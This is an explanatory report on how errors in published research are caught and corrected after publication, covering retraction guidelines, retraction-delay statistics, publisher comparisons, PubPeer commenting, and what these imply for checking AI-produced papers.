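# Checking AI-produced research after publication: public comments, replication and retraction

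## How an error in a published paper gets found and corrected

Post-publication scrutiny is the checking of a research paper after it has become public. Readers post comments, auditors search batches of papers for mistakes, other researchers repeat the work, and journals correct papers or retract them, which means telling readers not to rely on the findings. These checks add to peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists to read a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Reviewers miss some mistakes, and part of the work of catching them falls to later readers. AI systems can now write papers in large numbers, and whether post-publication scrutiny could keep a check on those too depends partly on how well it works for papers by people.

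### The path from error to correction

A paper becomes public when a journal puts it online or when the authors post a preprint, a version that no journal has reviewed. The UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO) advises journals to change the scholarly record as little as possible and to remove a paper only under strict criteria. So a journal normally corrects an article by attaching a notice or posting a new version, and the original stays on record.

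Someone then has to examine the paper, but this is usually nobody's job. Some scientists read a paper closely because they want to build on it. Other people, known as sleuths, search published papers for errors or fraud, usually without pay. Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates* describes how Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, became a sleuth after finding several papers that promoted the same gene in different cancers and had almost the same structure, though they allegedly came from unrelated authors and institutions. Even a careful reader might not have noticed a problem after reading only one of them.

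The errors a reader can notice also depend on what the authors have released. Sholto David, a volunteer, spotted published pictures of mice in studies from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that appeared to be identical, though they supposedly showed different stages of an experiment. Many other suspicions can be settled only with the original data. Those data are usually unavailable, according to the *Frequently asked questions* that set out the rules of PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper.

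Hardly anyone pays for this work. In Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*, Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the news site and database Retraction Watch, complained that for-profit publishers were "basically not paying for fraud or error detection twice", because peer review is patchy and sleuths do the later checking for free. The article also included a proposal to spend 0.1% of US federal research budgets on fraud detection, random data audits and replication studies. Rewards are rare and come after the work is done. David received one as the whistleblower in the Dana-Farber case, according to a separate Times Higher Education article. In 2026, the Center for Scientific Integrity, Retraction Watch's parent organization, opened a $2,500 award for people who find errors that lead to a correction or retraction.

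Anyone who notices a flaw can write to the journal's editor, contact the authors' university, or post a comment on PubPeer, which alerts the authors but does not judge whether the comment is right. The next step, adjudication, is deciding whether the reported flaw is real and what to do about it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that issues guidance to journals and publishers, divides this work between editors and institutions. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors judge the paper's credibility, while institutions judge the authors' intentions and culpability. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable should not wait for the university to finish its own inquiry. The large publishers now employ integrity teams to review allegations.

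Universities and journal editors both have reasons to hold back. *Fraud Hunters Sniffing Out Bogus Science* (RealClearInvestigations, 2025) points out that US universities have to police themselves while depending on the grants that published research brings in. They typically disclose nothing about their investigations, partly for fear of defamation suits. In *Concern noted*, Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017) report that some editors doubt they have the capacity or legal standing to investigate misconduct, and that an editor who avoids a case suffers no adverse consequences. One editor, Richard Smith, argued that journals "cannot provide due process" to the accused. COPE cannot compel anyone to act because it is not a regulator. Oransky and Byrne both told Bradford that publishers do not always respond when someone asks them to flag or remove a paper.

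If the editor does act, the journal publishes a notice, which readers have to see. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Scientific Misconduct* that a retraction should explain its reason, that the retraction and the article should link to each other, and that the journal should label the article as retracted in the abstract, the full text and the PDF. Readers still miss retractions. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* (2025) examines citations of a COVID-19 paper that The New England Journal of Medicine had retracted. Of 652 verified citations, 355 came more than three months after the retraction, and only 115 cited or noted the retraction.

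Some scientists think the last steps matter less than they seem to. Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter who also studies publishing, told Bradford that "the community just moves on from bad studies", and that an editorial note of concern could replace a retraction. Byrne answered that without flags the whole literature looks clean. Hanson is probably right about specialists, who hear which results failed, but he concedes that newcomers to a field do not, and neither do readers outside it.

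### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

A correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum, fixes a mistake without retracting the paper. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* reserves it for errors of fact that the authors or the journal should have recognized at the time of publication. "Matters of debate and evolving science" do not count as errors. A coding mistake that makes numbers wrong throughout a paper may still need only a correction if the direction of the conclusions stays the same. If an honest mistake changes the conclusions but the underlying science looks valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version after further review. An editor may reasonably leave a paper more than about ten years old uncorrected, because the authors or the data may no longer be available.

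An expression of concern is an editor's notice that a paper is in doubt while the facts are still unclear. COPE issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reported that an editor should publish one when the concerns are substantial and credible but there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when resolving a credible concern will take some time, such as several months. The editor may later correct the paper, retract it, or find that it needs no change. If the editor concludes that the matter can't be resolved, the notice can stay permanently.

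Many expressions of concern remain unresolved. Vaught and colleagues searched the biomedical database PubMed and other records up to August 2016 and found 230 expressions of concern, affecting 300 publications. By December 2016, journals had retracted a quarter of those publications. Among the notices from the last two years of the search, 31% of cases remained open. The study predates the current rules. It also describes a court case relevant to editors' fear of lawsuits, in which an author sued over four expressions of concern in the journal *Diabetes*. A US court dismissed the defamation claim, finding that such a notice is a statement of opinion.

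A retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings. Its purpose, according to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), is to correct the literature and not to punish the authors, and the editor has the final decision unless a conflict of interest stands in the way. The current version dates from September 4, 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* condenses the grounds roughly as follows:

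- clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, including through fabrication or falsification
- misrepresentation, for example through deception, fraud, identity theft or the undisclosed use of AI
- clear evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research, compromised peer review or failure to disclose a major conflict of interest
- authorship that nobody can verify, or serious concerns about who is accountable for the research
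- in a systematic review or meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), conclusions that depend on content which journals have since corrected or retracted

The earlier version of COPE's guidelines, summarized in COPE (2020), already covered unreliable findings, plagiarism and duplicate publication. Much of the new material responds to paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to authors. COPE also added rules for retracting papers in batches. Retraction Watch noted that because a mass retraction can include authors who had no part in the fraud, editors should offer a fresh review of their papers before the notices appear. COPE asks only that a notice come "as soon as possible" once the editor is convinced. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, called that too vague and wanted notices within a few weeks of a decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir,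 replied that the time an editor needs to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. Her point is fair for investigations, but Grey was asking about the wait after the decision.

Several of these grounds have nothing to do with whether the findings are true. A journal can retract a correct paper over copyright, or because its authors hid their use of AI, so the number of retractions is an imperfect measure of how many errors were caught.

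### Five measures

The path can fail at any step, and five measures help to locate the failure.

- Coverage: the share of papers that anyone examines critically after publication.
- Detection rate: the share of flawed papers examined in which someone notices the flaw.
- Precision: the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real.
- Action rate: the share of correctly reported flaws that lead to a correction, expression of concern or retraction.
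- Delay: the time from publication to a public notice of the flaw.

Three of them multiply:

share of flawed papers corrected = coverage × detection rate × action rate

Suppose that 100 papers contain a flaw. Readers examine 20 of them critically and notice the flaw in half of those, which leaves 10. Editors act on 60% of those reports, so 6 papers get a notice. Because the rates multiply, a low rate at one step limits the total even if the other rates are high. If editors acted on every report, the total would rise only to 10, since 80 of the flawed papers never had a critical reader.

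The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that people examine flawed papers as often as sound ones. Sleuths look for suspicious papers, so coverage of flawed papers may be higher than coverage overall. The second is that anyone who notices a flaw reports it, but Hanson's specialists notice flaws and move on without reporting them.

The product leaves out precision, but precision determines how much work adjudication takes. At a precision of 50%, the 10 correct reports in the example arrive mixed with 10 mistaken ones, and an editor has to investigate all 20 to find the correct ones. Many mistaken reports could therefore lower the action rate. Precision and the action rate are also hard to separate in real data. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's essay, cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications with reports on PubPeer, which found that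 journals had corrected only 21.5% of the publications. Some of the reports were presumably trivial or wrong, so the true action rate was probably higher.

### Honest error, fraud and fluke

A method that catches one kind of flaw in a paper may miss another. The standard way to find an honest error, such as a miscalculation or a bug in the code, is reproduction, which means rerunning the original analysis on the original data. If the results differ, something went wrong, though a reader can sometimes spot the error from the published numbers alone.

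Reproducing a paper's results from its original data rarely exposes fraud, because invented data that is analyzed correctly will reproduce perfectly. Signs of fabrication, such as a duplicated image or an impossible number, can expose it, as can an inquiry with access to laboratory records.

A fluke is even harder to detect, because the paper reporting it can be honest and correct in every line. Researchers commonly accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so about one in twenty tests of an effect that does not exist will come out positive. Only replication, testing the claim again with new data, is likely to expose a fluke, and a failed replication does not by itself show whether the original result was a fluke, a fraud or a mistake.

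Editors' rules differ on what should happen next. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* lists nonreproducible research as a cause of retraction, while ICMJE recommends addressing evolving science through letters and new publications. In practice, misconduct and other ethical violations account for most retractions (60% as of April 2026, by Bradford's count). A chance finding may well stay in the literature without any notice, and its readers may never find the later paper that contradicts it.

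### AI-produced research and the timing of checks

AI-produced research is research for which an AI system generated most of the analysis, argument or text, whether or not the paper names a person as author. The byline doesn't show whether a paper is AI-produced, because journals do not accept AI systems as authors. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of the guidance it added in January, ICMJE (2026) tells authors not to list AI as an author, makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI generates, and asks authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. A paper can follow these rules even if AI produced almost all of it.

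Under COPE's division of labor, an editor judges only whether a paper is reliable. This suits AI-produced papers, because the editor does not have to settle the awkward question of whether an AI system that invents a reference has committed fraud or made a mistake. But editors and commenters also count on authors to explain their methods and produce the data, and a person who merely submitted an AI system's output may be unable to do either.

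Oversight through post-publication checks relies on readers to catch flaws after the research is released. This limits harm only if someone finds the flaw before people act on the result, or if those people can undo what they did. A wrong figure in a literature review is easy to fix, but a laboratory can't recover months spent trying to build on an experiment that never took place, which is the damage Byrne worries about.

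People act on suspect papers. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications from a network that sold authorship. Policy documents cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12 and patents 480. Buying authorship does not make a finding false, so these numbers measure the reach of suspect work, not the harm from wrong results. Exposure did little to deter the authors. Of the 278 McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after the network became public knowledge in 2022, and 23% had a link to a grant.

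A committee can rewrite a clinical guideline after learning that a source was unsound, but it cannot undo the treatment that patients received in the meantime. When an error could cause harm that can't be undone, it has to be flagged before the result reaches a clinic. An expression of concern can help because an editor can publish it before knowing whether the paper is wrong, as long as somebody has already examined the paper and raised a credible doubt.

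## What retraction records show about speed and coverage

Retractions are the best-documented part of post-publication scrutiny. The Retraction Watch Database lists the dates of each retraction and the original paper, with codes for the reasons. Crossref, an organization that registers scholarly publications, acquired the database in 2023 and made it public. Researchers have since used it to measure how often journals retract papers, how long they take and how much publishers differ.

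### How many papers journals retract, and why

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. The count has since fallen. RetractBASE, an open database of retracted publications, lists 6,844 retraction notices for 2025, 18.5% fewer than for 2024, though some 2025 notices may not have reached the database yet. One publisher, Hindawi, also accounted for much of the 2023 peak. It retracted more than 10,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. The drop since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that research has improved.

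Raw counts also rise when scientists publish more. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, allowed for this by taking 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021 and calculating a rate for each publication year:

share retracted = retracted papers published that year ÷ all papers published that year

About 0.12% of papers from 2021 were retracted, or one in 830. This share had doubled every 5.6 years over the three decades. The share of authors with a retracted paper grew at almost the same pace. Venturini and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from worse papers and how much from better detection.

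The reasons vary. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analyzed 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026. A retraction can have several reasons, and the most common were:

- problems with the results or conclusions (39.2%)
- involvement of a third party, a label common in the cleanup of paper-mill articles (36.0%)
- plagiarism (30.8%)
- concerns about the data (25.5%)
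- concerns about the peer review (22.7%)

Hindawi accounts for a quarter of the sample, and about nine in ten of its retractions cite the first two reasons. Without Hindawi, the share for results or conclusions drops to about 22% and the share for third parties to about 18%.

These labels make it hard to tell how many retractions stem from honest error. "Data concerns" could mean a miscopied spreadsheet or an invented one. In RetractBASE, which uses somewhat sharper categories, fake peer review (16.6%), manipulation of data or images (10.9%) and plagiarism (6.8%) are far more common than methodological flaws (1.9%). Bradford's count of misconduct and other ethical violations leaves at most 40% of retractions for honest errors, publishers' own mistakes and unexplained cases. Retractions are mainly a record of caught misconduct, so they are much weaker evidence of how well science catches ordinary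 mistakes.

One category to watch is computer-generated content. The number of publications that RetractBASE lists under it more than tripled in 2025.

### How long a retraction takes

*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 retracted research articles from 1923 to 2023. The average was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, and the median was 640 days, or about 21 months. A quarter of the retractions came within 285 days, a quarter took longer than 1,387 days, and the slowest took 81 years. Venturini and colleagues found a similar median, about two years, for papers from the last decade of their data.

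The average is higher than the median because a minority of very slow cases raise it. Suppose journals retract five papers after 100, 300, 600, 1,400 and 2,900 days. The median is the middle value, 600 days, and the average is 1,060. If the slowest retraction had taken ten years longer, the average would rise to 1,790 days but the median would still be 600. The delays Joëts and Mignon studied have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1,225 days. That is more than the average, and since no delay can be shorter than zero, most of the spread has to come from slow cases.

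The median time to retraction better describes a typical case. The average may matter more for judging harm, because a flawed paper that goes unretracted for ten years can mislead readers throughout that time.

Joëts and Mignon found that the time to retraction varied with the reason. Compared with retractions for unspecified reasons, those over data problems took 51% longer, those over plagiarism took 12.5% longer, and those over faulty referencing took 17% less time. The gap between data and referencing problems makes sense, since an editor can check a reference in minutes but may need the authors' cooperation to check their data. Retractions also took 16% longer when the journal or publisher investigated.

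Retraction rates for recent papers are misleadingly low, because many of the retractions haven't happened yet. Suppose that journals will eventually retract 120 of every 100,000 papers published this year. If the delays match those in Joëts and Mignon's sample, journals will have retracted only 30 of them after nine months, 60 after 21 months and 90 after nearly four years. The actual delays are probably longer, because the sample contains only papers that journals had already retracted by 2023. It leaves out, for example, a 2020 paper retracted in 2026. Because of these delays, Venturini and colleagues ended their analysis with papers from 2021, and they warn that the figures for 2018 to 2021 may still be incomplete.

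The same bias can make journals seem to be retracting papers faster. Venturini and colleagues found that the median delay before retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for recent ones. Joëts and Mignon estimated that the delay shrinks by 7% with each later year of publication. Both teams take this as a sign of faster detection or closer scrutiny, which may explain part of it. But in data from October 2025, the delay can be at most five years for a paper published in 2021, compared with 33 for one published in 1992. A fairer test would compare how many papers from each year were retracted within, say, two years of publication.

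The bias is severe for AI-produced research because AI systems have only recently been able to write papers in large numbers. Most such papers are younger than the typical delay before retraction, so a low retraction rate among them would not yet be evidence that they are sound.

### Differences between publishers

Oppenlaender's comparison shows that much depends on a paper's publisher. IEEE and ACM are professional societies in engineering and computing, and PLoS publishes open-access journals.

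| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay (days) | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 41 | Misconduct |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 189 | Compromised peer review |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 | Results or conclusions |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 | Third party |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 | Results or conclusions |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 651 | Third party |
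| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 | Results or conclusions |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.46 | 818 | Compromised peer review |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 | Third party |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 | Data concerns |

Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, and the median delay before retraction at PLoS is about 38 times that at IEEE. Some of this variation comes from differences between the papers, since paper mills target some journals much more than others. But publishers also differ in how willing they are to act. Hindawi's retractions surged after Wiley bought it and its journals came under investigation. SAGE bought IOS Press in November 2023, and the following year it retracted more than 450 papers from a journal it had acquired. In both cases, many of the flawed papers had been published before the new owner took over.

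ACM and IEEE both publish mostly computing and engineering research and rely heavily on conference papers, but IEEE retracts papers at three times ACM's rate. IEEE announced in 2019 that it was looking for problem papers on its own initiative. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high" in its policy. Nearly all of ACM's retractions come from two conference proceedings that it retracted together in 2021. The data include no ACM retractions for plagiarism and none from before 2020, although ACM's digital library opened in 1997.

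Oppenlaender considers three explanations for ACM's record: less misconduct, weaker detection and a stricter threshold for retraction. He thinks the threshold explains the most. That is plausible, but we can't tell from retraction counts whether a publisher finds problems and declines to act or seldom looks for them. ACM also moves removed works to a private archive, so outsiders can't check what is missing from the count.

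A short delay does not always indicate good practice either. IEEE gave little or no explanation for more than nine in ten of its retractions, so readers often can't learn what was wrong with the paper. PLoS is the slowest of the ten, but 15% of its entries in the database are expressions of concern, compared with almost none at IEEE. PLoS therefore warned some readers long before it retracted the paper, and its delay to a first public notice is shorter than the delay shown in the table.

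National differences are just as hard to interpret. About 65% of the retracted papers had an author affiliated with an institution in China, though such institutions produced only 16.5% of the ten publishers' papers. Oppenlaender points to paper mills and pressure to publish. Venturini and colleagues add that journals may examine papers by non-native speakers of English more closely, which would raise the number of retractions even if the papers were no worse.

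The data also give a rough indication of how often retractions are justified. Publishers reinstated only 98 papers after retracting them, and 86 of those were Elsevier's. Wrongful retractions may be rare, or authors may seldom get them overturned.

### Mass retractions and single investigations

Mass retractions now make up much of the total. They usually start with a pattern across many papers rather than a doubt about one. The journal Heliyon alone retracted 620 articles in 2025, according to RetractBASE.

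The pattern often has little to do with whether the findings are true. Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers containing tortured phrases, the odd synonyms that result when someone rewords a text to get past a plagiarism detector. One paper described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably meaning smart grids and smart homes. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reported that Science of the Total Environment had retracted 165 papers in the first nine months of 2026, most of them over suspicious changes of authorship or editors' conflicts of interest. Signs like these are easy to search for, and an editor can act on them without repeating the research.

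Even so, clearing a batch can take years. In early 2021, Taylor & Francis became concerned about a spike in submissions to its journal Bioengineered and repeated requests to change authorship, according to the publisher's *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*. It added safeguards against new paper-mill submissions, but hundreds of suspect papers already in print still had no warning in March 2025. That month, a group led by René Aquarius, a researcher and sleuth at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, posted a preprint about the journal's published articles. Aquarius had examined some 900 of them and found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in about a quarter, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Journal stops publishing papers amid investigation into suspected misconduct*.

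Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) reported that a preprint credited Taylor & Francis with apparently having "stemmed the tide" of new paper mill submissions to its journal *Bioengineered* while leaving a backlog of old ones. That spring, Clarivate removed the journal from Web of Science, its index of scholarly journals. In July 2025, Taylor & Francis stopped accepting submissions to the journal to concentrate on the investigation, and it marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation. In October 2026 it retracted 119 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). This was more than five years after the publisher first noticed a problem.

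In terms of the five measures, slow adjudication held Bioengineered back in 2025 and 2026, rather than coverage or detection. A small team had already searched hundreds of papers and published what it found. Adjudication was slow even with a large publisher working on it and no new submissions to handle. The notices on the 1,000 articles did at least warn readers more than a year before many of the decisions.

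Individual cases can also be slow. In November 2026, Elsevier was still investigating a plagiarism case a year after the allegations and an author's request for a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Plagiarism is one of the easier charges to check, because an editor can compare the two texts.

Batch retractions make statistics on delay harder to interpret. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers at once, each paper's delay depends mostly on when the cleanup happened, and one large cleanup can shift the median for the whole literature. Batch retractions also suggest that journals could deal most easily with AI-produced papers that share a telltale feature, such as the same template or the same invented references, because an editor can treat them as a group. A paper with an error not shared by others would still need a separate investigation.

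### Whether notices reach readers

By the time a journal retracts a paper, public interest in it has usually faded. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers, including on social media, news sites, blogs and Wikipedia, and compared each paper with five similar ones that had not been retracted. In the six months after publication, the papers that were later retracted got more attention than the others, even in news outlets known for good science reporting. On Twitter, this was still true after the researchers excluded posts that criticized the paper. But in the last month before retraction, 93.6% of the retracted papers had no mentions at all. Excluding posts about the retraction itself, mentions fell no faster after the retraction than before it.

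This is strong evidence that retractions come too late to stop a flawed finding from spreading in the news, but weaker evidence about harm. Online attention fades quickly for nearly every paper, flawed or not, while researchers and doctors may rely on a paper for years.

Notices have more time to affect citations, but they may not reduce them either. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study of clinical trials with suspected integrity problems. Citations of the trials peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, so a retraction after the typical two years would come well before the peak. Yet the researchers found "little evidence" that retractions, expressions of concern or other notices meaningfully changed how often people cited the papers. This did not surprise them, because the notices had taken years to appear. Citations of the retracted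 COVID-19 paper in The New England Journal of Medicine are consistent with this finding.

Wikipedia is a useful test because it keeps every past version of its pages. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English site. About half were added before the retraction, and another 20% were added afterwards with no warning in the text. The median time until someone removed one of these problem citations or added a warning beside it was 3.68 years, measured from the retraction or the citation, whichever came later. When data collection ended in October 2024, 33% of the problem citations remained uncorrected.

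Those uncorrected citations raise the same difficulty as recent papers that have not yet been retracted. Leaving them out would have made the median too short, because it would have covered only the citations that somebody corrected. The researchers instead used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that counts each unfinished case as uncorrected up to the last day of observation. This worked because they knew which citations needed correcting. Nobody has such a list of flawed papers, so the method can't correct the figures on retraction delays.

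A program called RetractionBot adds warnings to Wikipedia's reference lists, but Shi and colleagues did not count these as repairs because many readers never look at the references. Citations that the bot had flagged tended to be fixed sooner, which suggests that an automatic alert helps even if a person still has to make the repair. The median time to repair was about 228 days in the physical sciences but five years in the health sciences, where a misled reader could come to harm.

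The papers behind these citations had also taken a median of more than five years to be retracted, roughly three times the median in Joëts and Mignon's sample. Perhaps the overall median is shorter because it includes so many obscure papers that publishers retracted in batches, while papers that people read and cite stay in the literature much longer before retraction.

### Flaws that nobody reported

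A retraction database contains only cases that completed the process. It omits flaws that nobody noticed, complaints that editors rejected or never answered, and most ordinary corrections. These records therefore cannot be used to calculate the action rate, let alone coverage.

The formula for the share of flawed papers corrected makes the problem concrete. Leaving aside corrections and retractions for reasons other than error, it gives:

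share of papers retracted = share of papers flawed × coverage × detection rate × action rate

Retraction records show the share of all papers that journals retract, about 0.12% for 2021, but not the share of flawed papers they retract. That depends on how many papers are flawed. If 0.2% of papers are flawed, journals retract 60% of the flawed ones. If 2% are flawed, journals retract 6% of them, and if 12% are flawed, they retract only 1%.

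The lowest of those figures for flawed papers is probably too low. Venturini and colleagues cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admit to serious misconduct, and honest errors would add to that. But the 2% is a share of scientists, not papers, and people may not answer truthfully. Finding the real number requires an audit that checks papers nobody has complained about.

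## What public comments on papers have caught

Public comments record many complaints that retraction databases leave out. Most of the evidence comes from PubPeer, but journals also print letters about papers they have published, and preprint servers let readers comment.

### PubPeer and PubMed Commons

PubPeer opened in October 2012. Brandon Stell, a neuroscientist in Paris and one of its three founders, wanted an online version of a journal club, a meeting where scientists discuss a recent paper. At first nobody could comment anonymously. Researchers told the founders that they were afraid to criticize senior colleagues openly (Caron, Lye and colleagues, *The PubPeer conundrum*, 2024). Comments increased substantially after the site allowed anonymity in March 2013. By November 2026 the site had more than half a million comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make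 a difference?* (2026).

PubPeer publishes comments from trusted accounts immediately. Moderators check other comments first, which can take a week. A comment must rest on facts, logic and information that anyone can verify, and it can't accuse anyone of misconduct. For example, a reader may show that two images match but may not write that the authors faked one. Moderators also reject hearsay, obvious mistakes and most results from automatic image-analysis tools, because commenters almost never interpret those results correctly. They do not otherwise review the science.

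The authors can reply at any time, but the comment normally stays up even if their reply is convincing. Browser plugins mark papers that have comments, including in PubMed search results. Publishers can follow new comments through a dashboard. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who blogs as deevybee, estimates in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026) that one employee could check the new comments in about 40 minutes a day.

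The US National Institutes of Health ran a rival service, PubMed Commons, from 2013 to 2018. Comments appeared in PubMed itself, where researchers were already looking for papers. Commenters had to use their real names and have publications of their own. NCBI's *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018) attributed the closure to minimal use, with comments on only 6,000 of PubMed's 28 million articles.

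The ban on anonymity may have been the main reason, according to Science Integrity Digest's *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019). Mike Tatham, a University of Dundee scientist who had used the service, made a similar point in a comment on the closure notice. Researchers review one another's papers and grant applications, so anyone who criticizes a colleague by name risks retribution. Poor publicity may also have contributed, since another reader learned of the service only when it was closing. But the rise in PubPeer comments after March 2013 supports the view that anonymity matters.

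### Few papers get a comment

PubPeer's half million comments would reach less than 0.5% of the 107 million papers that Venturini and colleagues counted for 1992 to 2021, even if each comment concerned a different paper. The true share is lower because some papers receive several comments. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, 2023) is based on about 86,000 comments on nearly 25,000 publications, or 3.5 per publication. At that rate, half a million comments would cover about 0.13% of the papers. The share of papers read critically is higher, because many people read a paper critically without posting anything.

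Journals have their own channels for criticism, such as letters to the editor. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the policies of 330 leading journals in 22 fields. Of these, 37% offered no way to publish a critique. Others set tight limits. The Lancet allowed letters of up to 250 words within two weeks of publication, and The New England Journal of Medicine allowed up to 175 words within three weeks.

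The team then took a random sample of 2,066 research articles from 2018, all from journals that accepted critiques. By 2021, 39 (1.9%) linked to at least one critique. The share was 13% in clinical medicine and zero in 15 of the 22 fields. Some journals may have failed to add links, since a separate count found about six critiques for every 100 research articles.

Of the 58 critiques linked to the sampled articles, two led to a correction. Authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those replies they maintained that their conclusions still held. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right, so the critiques may have been weak or the authors may have been stubborn. Only seven critiques contained new data or a new analysis, perhaps because data were available for few of the original articles.

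Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints*, found that 7.3% of the 52,736 preprints posted on these two biomedical servers in 2020 had received a comment by March 2021. The pandemic probably raised that figure, because COVID-19 preprints attracted unusual attention. The median comment was 43 words long. Of the 1,125 comments that outsiders wrote about a preprint's content, 62% included a criticism, correction or suggestion, but only 9% explicitly questioned a conclusion, and no more than 2% added data or analyses.

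Preprint comments come quickly. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* looked at preprints with exactly one comment and found that outsiders' comments came a median of 23 days after the preprint appeared. The letters in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample took a median of 133 days.

Organized reviews were more thorough than spontaneous ones. Journal clubs, university classes and similar groups wrote 75 of the comments that Carneiro and colleagues analyzed. These comments had a median length of 426 words, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion. This suggests that assigning people to read papers produces more useful criticism than waiting for volunteers.

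### What commenters find

PubPeer commenters mostly report suspicious images. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós used keywords to sort 17,244 commented papers by type of problem, then checked whether the journal had published a correction, expression of concern or retraction.

| What the comments reported | Papers | Share of sample | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images or data | 10,989 | 63.7% | 20.5% |
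| Disagreement over methods or interpretation | 2,539 | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| Plagiarism, fake peer review and other publishing fraud | 1,698 | 9.8% | 29.4% |
| Methodological flaws | 1,195 | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 2.4% | 21.1% |
| Missing information | 284 | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Nothing wrong (praise) | 131 | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The table understates statistical errors, because the researchers left out more than 11,000 automated posts, including those from a program that checks statistics.

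*Classification and analysis of PubPeer comments* (Ortega, 2022) found that about 57% of the papers with reported errors or misconduct came from the life sciences and 20% from the health sciences. The physical sciences accounted for 12%, although they have far more journals, and the social sciences and humanities for 3%. This is probably because readers can check some kinds of evidence more easily than others. Many biology papers rely on Western blots, images in which dark bands show the proteins in a sample. Anyone with a good eye can spot the same band in two places, without the original data or much knowledge of the topic. A wrong assumption in a statistical model takes an expert much longer to find. Ortega also found "super commenters", who go through publications systematically, which is easier to do with images than with arguments.

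Wager and Veitch, in *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, read every PubPeer comment posted by the end of 2016 on research articles in three medical journals, BMC Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet. They found 177 comments on 99 articles, more than half of them imported from PubMed Commons. Only 12 comments, on nine articles, raised issues that might require the journal to act. Seven of these concerned possible fraud or plagiarism, and five identified errors, mainly wrong trial registration numbers. Another 29 comments questioned the methods, and a third of all the comments contained little more than a link.

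Ortega and Delgado-Quirós think this count of issues requiring action is too low, because a serious flaw in the methods can also justify a notice. If each of the 20 articles with criticized methods deserved one, the number of articles needing action would roughly triple.

In Wager and Veitch's data, commenters signed 26 of the 29 comments about methods but only two of the seven about possible misconduct. The numbers are small, but they suggest that scientists will debate methods under their own names and want anonymity when they suspect fraud. If so, the closure of PubMed Commons removed a venue for criticism of methods, which PubPeer gets less of.

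### How often journals act

The 21.5% figure cited in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* comes from Ortega and Delgado-Quirós. It is the share of papers that had a notice, out of 14,290 whose comments reported an error or misconduct. This is the rate at which journals acted on real problems only if every report was correct. If half were correct, and journals ignored all the mistaken ones, the rate would be 43%, and if 80% were correct, it would be 27%.

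Some cases were also still open. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós put the delay between a comment and the notice at 296 days for a correction and 541 days for a retraction. They extended the trend from older papers to estimate that 34% of the troublesome papers from 2019 would eventually receive a notice. Newer figures from PubPeer suggest a shorter wait, a median of ten months from first comment to retraction, but these figures cover only retracted papers.

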